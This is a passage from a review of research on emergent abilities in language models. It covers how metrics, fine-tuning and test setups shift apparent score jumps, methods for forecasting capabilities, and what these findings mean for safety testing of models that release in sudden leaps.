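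A threshold of this kind could not vanish completely. Accuracy doesn't stay below chance except by accident, but a straight line extended to low enough compute would fall below it, so the curve has to flatten somewhere. The experiment supports a large shift in the threshold, which removes the jump for anyone interested only in models trained with more than about 10²¹ FLOPs.

A group of models can also shift gradually even if a single model changes suddenly. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained the same model many times from different random starting points. In one set, they reset parts of two small Qwen models and continued training them on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions from the same source that Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors used. The runs fell into separate clusters of failures and successes. As scale increased, the chance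 of a successful run rose smoothly, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of loss when the practice questions made up 10% or 20% of the mixture. Resetting part of a model may make luck matter more than it does in ordinary training. Still, nearly all studies of emergence have only one run per model, so their graphs cannot show whether a jump comes from scale or from a few lucky runs.

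Changing the data can also create a jump. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how much of the biographical information models learned. They found abrupt transitions as the model grew and as the share of biographies grew, even when they measured loss. So more relevant data does not always make progress smooth, and the straight lines for MMLU and GSM8K may not hold for tasks where a model has to learn new facts.

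Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two samples of 1,186 and 4,569 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Berti and colleagues count this as evidence for gradual emergence. But if training on the test task determines where each model family's threshold lies, pooling thousands of models with different training would make many separate jumps look like a gradual rise. The result therefore fits the training-data account at least as well as it fits an absence of jumps.

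### Revealing an ability or teaching it

When a small model scores above chance only after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an ability it already had or taught it something new. For MMLU, most of the evidence suggests that the ability was already there. The 64,000 practice questions contain about 19 million tokens, while the Pythia models were pretrained on 300 billion. So little text could hardly supply the knowledge for 57 subjects, but it could teach a model to answer with the right letter. The cloze results show that models had some of this knowledge without any fine-tuning. Because the MMLU practice data also closed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, the benefit seems to come more from practising this kind of task than from the facts in the questions.

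The case is weaker for GSM8K. The model writes a solution instead of choosing a lettered answer, so letters cannot confuse it, and no easier format has revealed a hidden ability to solve the problems. The practice data are mathematics problems with solutions, from which a model could learn new methods. After 64,000 examples, the GSM8K threshold had fallen by a factor of five, compared with 23 for MMLU, although examples in the two datasets are about the same length (some 300 tokens). The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if models had to learn more from fine-tuning in mathematics.

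"Artifact" therefore describes only part of what happens. Anyone who infers from flat MMLU scores that small models know no history or law has been misled by the multiple-choice format. But the scores do accurately show that small models cannot answer lettered questions without practice. On GSM8K, fine-tuning changes the model and not just the measurement, much as an algebra course changes a student. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead use the term "confounding", meaning that comparisons between models mix the effects of scale and practice. That term fits both benchmarks and does not imply that the ability was there all along.

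Accuracy curves alone may not settle the question. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose argument Berti and colleagues adopt, hold that researchers should call an ability emergent only if they can identify a new internal mechanism that explains it. By that standard, researchers would examine the internals of a small Pythia model before and after fine-tuning to see whether the training built a mechanism for arithmetic or connected one that already existed. The experiments on MMLU and GSM8K did not include such a test.

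### What remains of the case for scale

Wei and colleagues could fairly reply that an ability is emergent by their definition if small models fail under few-shot prompting and large ones succeed, even if the small models succeed after 64,000 practice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors themselves describe the scaling curves after fine-tuning as those of specialist models, whereas Wei and colleagues were writing about general ones.

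Wei and colleagues also expected thresholds to move. For example, instruction tuning at first helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. They also cited work in which a model suddenly learned a rule of syntax once examples of it were frequent enough in the training data, with size and compute held constant.

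The ability that needs scale may be learning from few-shot prompts, which include a few solved examples of the task. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four model families on 22 tasks and found that, without such examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two. If large models are better at learning a task from a few examples, fine-tuning gives small models another way to learn it. The jump would then be a real effect of scale, but it would reflect one general ability rather than dozens of separate ones.

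Accepting this defence means giving up the idea that an ability emerges at a fixed scale. If an ability appears at 10²² FLOPs with one training mixture and at 10²¹ with another, a statement about when it emerges must also specify the training data. The defence is also harder to apply to newer models, whose pretraining may have included the task.

Another argument is that some tasks require a large enough model. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, process their input through a stack of layers. Wei and colleagues suggested that a problem with *l* successive steps might need a number of layers that grows in proportion to *l*. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, derived a lower limit for one such task, in which the model has to follow a chain of references, as in "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", and give the answer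 at once. For a chain of *D* steps, the model needs at least log₃(2*D*) layers. The proof assumes that one position in the text can draw on another only if the two already share some information, and that it then receives everything stored there, so the number of items stored at a position can at most triple with each layer.

For five steps the formula gives log₃ 10 ≈ 2.1, so the network needs at least three layers. Training cannot overcome this limit in a network with only two, which Muşat regards as a very strong argument against calling emergent abilities a mirage. It shows that a jump can, in principle, have a cause other than metrics and data. It is less convincing as an explanation of the jumps on MMLU and GSM8K, because the minimum number of layers grows so slowly with the number of steps. By this formula, six layers could be enough for chains of up to 364 steps, although real networks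 may need more than the minimum. A model that writes out its intermediate steps, as models usually do on GSM8K, also need not complete the whole chain in one pass.

Muşat's experiments show that training also matters. In small transformers of one to eight layers, longer chains needed more layers, as the theory predicts. But the networks learned the task only when their training targets included every intermediate item in the chain. Networks of every depth failed on three-step chains when trained on the final answer alone.

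The three accounts differ on what should remove a jump. The first row of this table gives the view of Wei and colleagues, the second that of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, and the third that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

| Main cause of the jump | What removes it | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, for a given way of training and prompting | Nothing has to, though better data or methods can move it to smaller models | Smaller models with the same training and prompting already show the ability, or their scores predict the jump |
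| A metric that turns smooth progress into a sudden rise, together with small test sets | A continuous metric and more test questions | The jump remains under continuous metrics, as it does on MMLU under the Brier score |
| Too little practice on the test task, or unequal practice between models | Enough fine-tuning on the same task data or, for multiple-choice tests, the cloze format | The jump stays at the same scale after ample practice, for instance because smaller models have too few layers |

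## Forecasting future abilities and sudden gains that matter for safety

If small models fail a test mainly for lack of practice, researchers may be able to forecast how large models will do by giving the small ones that practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend two ways to make scores more predictable while keeping accuracy as the metric. For multiple-choice tests of knowledge, they prefer the cloze format when predictability matters, because these tests are meant to measure knowledge more than skill at picking letters. For any task with enough suitable data, they suggest fine-tuning models of every size on the same data and fitting a scaling law to the results.

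They write that such a law for specialist models "might be preferable" to one for generalist models for some tasks, such as labelling legal texts, or for some purposes, such as safety. They do not explain why it might be preferable for safety. One reason could be that anyone who wants to misuse an open model can fine-tune it, so its abilities after fine-tuning may matter more than how it responds to prompts beforehand.

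After fine-tuning, a straight line explained 95% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores. But the researchers fitted that line to small and large models together, so it does not show how well the small models' scores alone would have predicted the large models' scores. The result also applies only to fine-tuned models, and a developer may want to know how a future model will perform with a few-shot prompt.

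### Turning the shift into a forecast

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems. Snell and colleagues asked whether researchers whose models all score at chance can predict when more capable models will start to do better. They used checkpoints, copies saved at intervals during training, of the open OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured scale by pretraining loss instead of compute, because models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks, both before and after fine-tuning. A single training run could therefore supply many points on the curve of performance against loss.

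Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the checkpoints on different amounts of task data, including samples of only a few hundred examples.
2. For each amount of data, find the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. With more data, weaker models pass this threshold.
3. Fit a curve to the thresholds, which the researchers call an emergence law. The threshold loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the number of examples, raised to some power. In symbols, E = k·(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples and the data determine k, α and C.
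4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The loss at that point is the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

In practice they fitted the second and third steps together, giving more weight to the smallest samples because these are closest to few-shot use. They also calculated a range of plausible thresholds around each forecast.

To test the method, they made forecasts for MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (common sense) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). They based the forecasts on the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored at or near chance, and checked the forecasts against the larger models. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

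They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, a forecast succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the threshold. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K result slightly overstates how early forecasting works, because it counts the earliest success even though a forecast from somewhat better models narrowly failed.

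A fourfold increase in compute is a short range for a forecast. PaLM needed about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3 to beat chance on Word in Context, so a forecast with that range would have missed it. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, which were for abilities that had already risen above chance.

They also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of its problems. They estimated the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. The predicted threshold was about 0.15 nats beyond that model, which corresponded to more than four times as many parameters, so an error of 0.1 nats would be large for models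 of that size.

The method may not work for models that have a different architecture or that learned from another model's outputs. The researchers also doubt whether it would work for agents, which carry out long tasks by taking many actions, and this matters more for safety. An agent may have to combine many skills, and fine-tuning on a limited amount of data often does little for a model's general abilities. The forecast could then fail because the fine-tuned models never show the ability.

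### What a low score can hide

Snell and colleagues give safety as one reason for their work, because policymakers need time to prepare for abilities such as deception, help with biological weapons and writing malicious software. Their experiments tested none of these abilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not discuss dangerous abilities, so any lesson for safety testing is an inference from their results.

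The clearest inference is that a chance-level score does not show that an ability is out of reach. On a four-option test of hazardous knowledge, a small model might score 25% because it cannot match the facts it knows to the answer letters. A cloze version of the test would be a better check. The multiple-choice format could also make a newer model look more dangerous than an older one, since it might score higher without having any more hazardous knowledge.

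This also means that someone could unlock an ability with modest task training and no increase in scale. If a developer had assumed that no model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs beats chance on MMLU, fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions would have shown that limit to be about 18 times too high. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes another example, in which a team from Nvidia won the foundation's 2025 contest with a model of only 4 billion parameters. The team trained the model on synthetic puzzles and continued training it during the test. It solved 24% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that each have their own hidden rule.

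A safety tester could fine-tune a model before drawing conclusions from a low score, but this requires suitable data. Examples of a dangerous task may be scarce or secret, and collecting them may itself be risky. If the model succeeds after fine-tuning, the ability is within reach, but if it fails, the data may have been poor.

### Testing with one labelled example

Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel of the Technical University of Munich tried to remove the need for a training set. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, they use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They first train the model on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task. They then train it on the benchmark's own questions without the correct answers. The model answers each question 32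 times, and they reward answers that match the most common one.

Both stages can be necessary. On a benchmark of hospital cases, a small Qwen model trained without the first stage had an accuracy of 25%. It learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because it earned the reward whenever its answers agreed.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions of it that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions had led the base model by an average of 27 percentage points, but this lead nearly vanished after all the models received the same preparation. Models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 (distillation) kept an advantage, so the method does not make all models equal. The size of the original gap is less certain, because Wang and Heckel took those scores from earlier papers, whose test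 conditions may have differed.

The gains can be very large. An earlier paper reported that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After the two stages, it scored 40.5%. On the hospital cases, Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did about as well as doctors. The second stage rewards only answers that a model already tends to give, so these gains suggest that much of the ability was there beforehand.

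Training on the test questions, even without their answers, might improve scores on those questions alone. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of a MATH500 sample and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves. The choice of the first example also mattered little, changing the MATH500 score by less than one point. Ordinary fine-tuning was much less stable. One model's MATH500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four reasoning datasets supplied its 1,000 training examples. A safety tester who used only the least helpful dataset would have seriously underestimated the model.

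The method is also faster than ordinary fine-tuning. For one small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long. But Wang and Heckel say it does not suit writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor sign that they are correct, and they have not yet extended it to agents. Hacking involves both, so the method offers little help with one of the abilities that most concern safety testers. It could also help someone misuse a model, because it needs so little data.

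### Predicting which skill comes next

Researchers might be able to forecast some abilities without any task training if models learn skills in a regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. They tested the models on 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 tasks that combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

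They recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task and compared the order between every pair of models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. Copying text came early, followed by simple operations on words, then translation and harder combinations. The order was similar even between models trained mainly on code and models trained mainly on ordinary language. This is compatible with the evidence that training data moves thresholds, because data can change when a skill appears without changing the order much.

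Models usually learned a combined task no earlier than its parts, as one would expect, but 22 of 76 cases were exceptions. Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change during training by comparing the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on other tasks. Their predictions accounted for roughly 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model.

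If models acquire skills in a regular order, safety testers could use that order as a warning. If they knew which simpler skills a dangerous task required, a model that had acquired most of them would deserve closer attention. The study supports this only for very simple tasks, and testers could not tell from the order alone how soon the next skill will appear. The regularity also depends on how success is defined. The correlations fell substantially when the researchers defined it as reaching a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed level of accuracy.

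### Jumps between releases in 2026

Some of the most striking recent gains came on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles. A model plays unfamiliar games without being given the rules or the goal, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. ARC Prize's results list OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 at 99.95% in September.

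Part of this rise came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old messages, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no further training. A low score can therefore come from how testers run a model as well as from lack of practice.

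ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both kinds of setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup in November and 70.3% on the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the 70.3% figure from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The setup cannot explain the whole gain, since scores on the standard one also rose from below 1% to 70.3% in eight months. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change". Before launching the benchmark, its designers had expected AI to need more moves than people even in games it could solve, but on the adapted setup Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

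Practice on similar tasks might explain another part of the gain. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, until little in the private test is new to the model. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention it. Such practice is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make it less useful, but its report on GPT-6 Astra does not examine how much the model had practised on similar games.

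Hacking is a case with more direct consequences. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

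Progress looks more regular on a broader measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that rate, a model series would go from a one-hour horizon to a four-hour horizon in about seven months. Someone who follows only the four-hour tasks may still see this steady trend as a sudden gain.

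The gains on ARC-AGI-3, in hacking and in time horizons all appeared between successive releases. Emergence, as Wei and colleagues use the term, concerns differences between smaller and larger models with similar training, but successive releases may differ in size, data, fine-tuning and tools all at once. The 2024 experiments, on open models with at most 70 billion parameters, do not explain the 2026 gains or give any reason to dismiss them as artifacts. To find out how much practice contributed, researchers would have to give earlier models the same training on games or hacking tasks and retest them, which for closed models would require the developers' cooperation.
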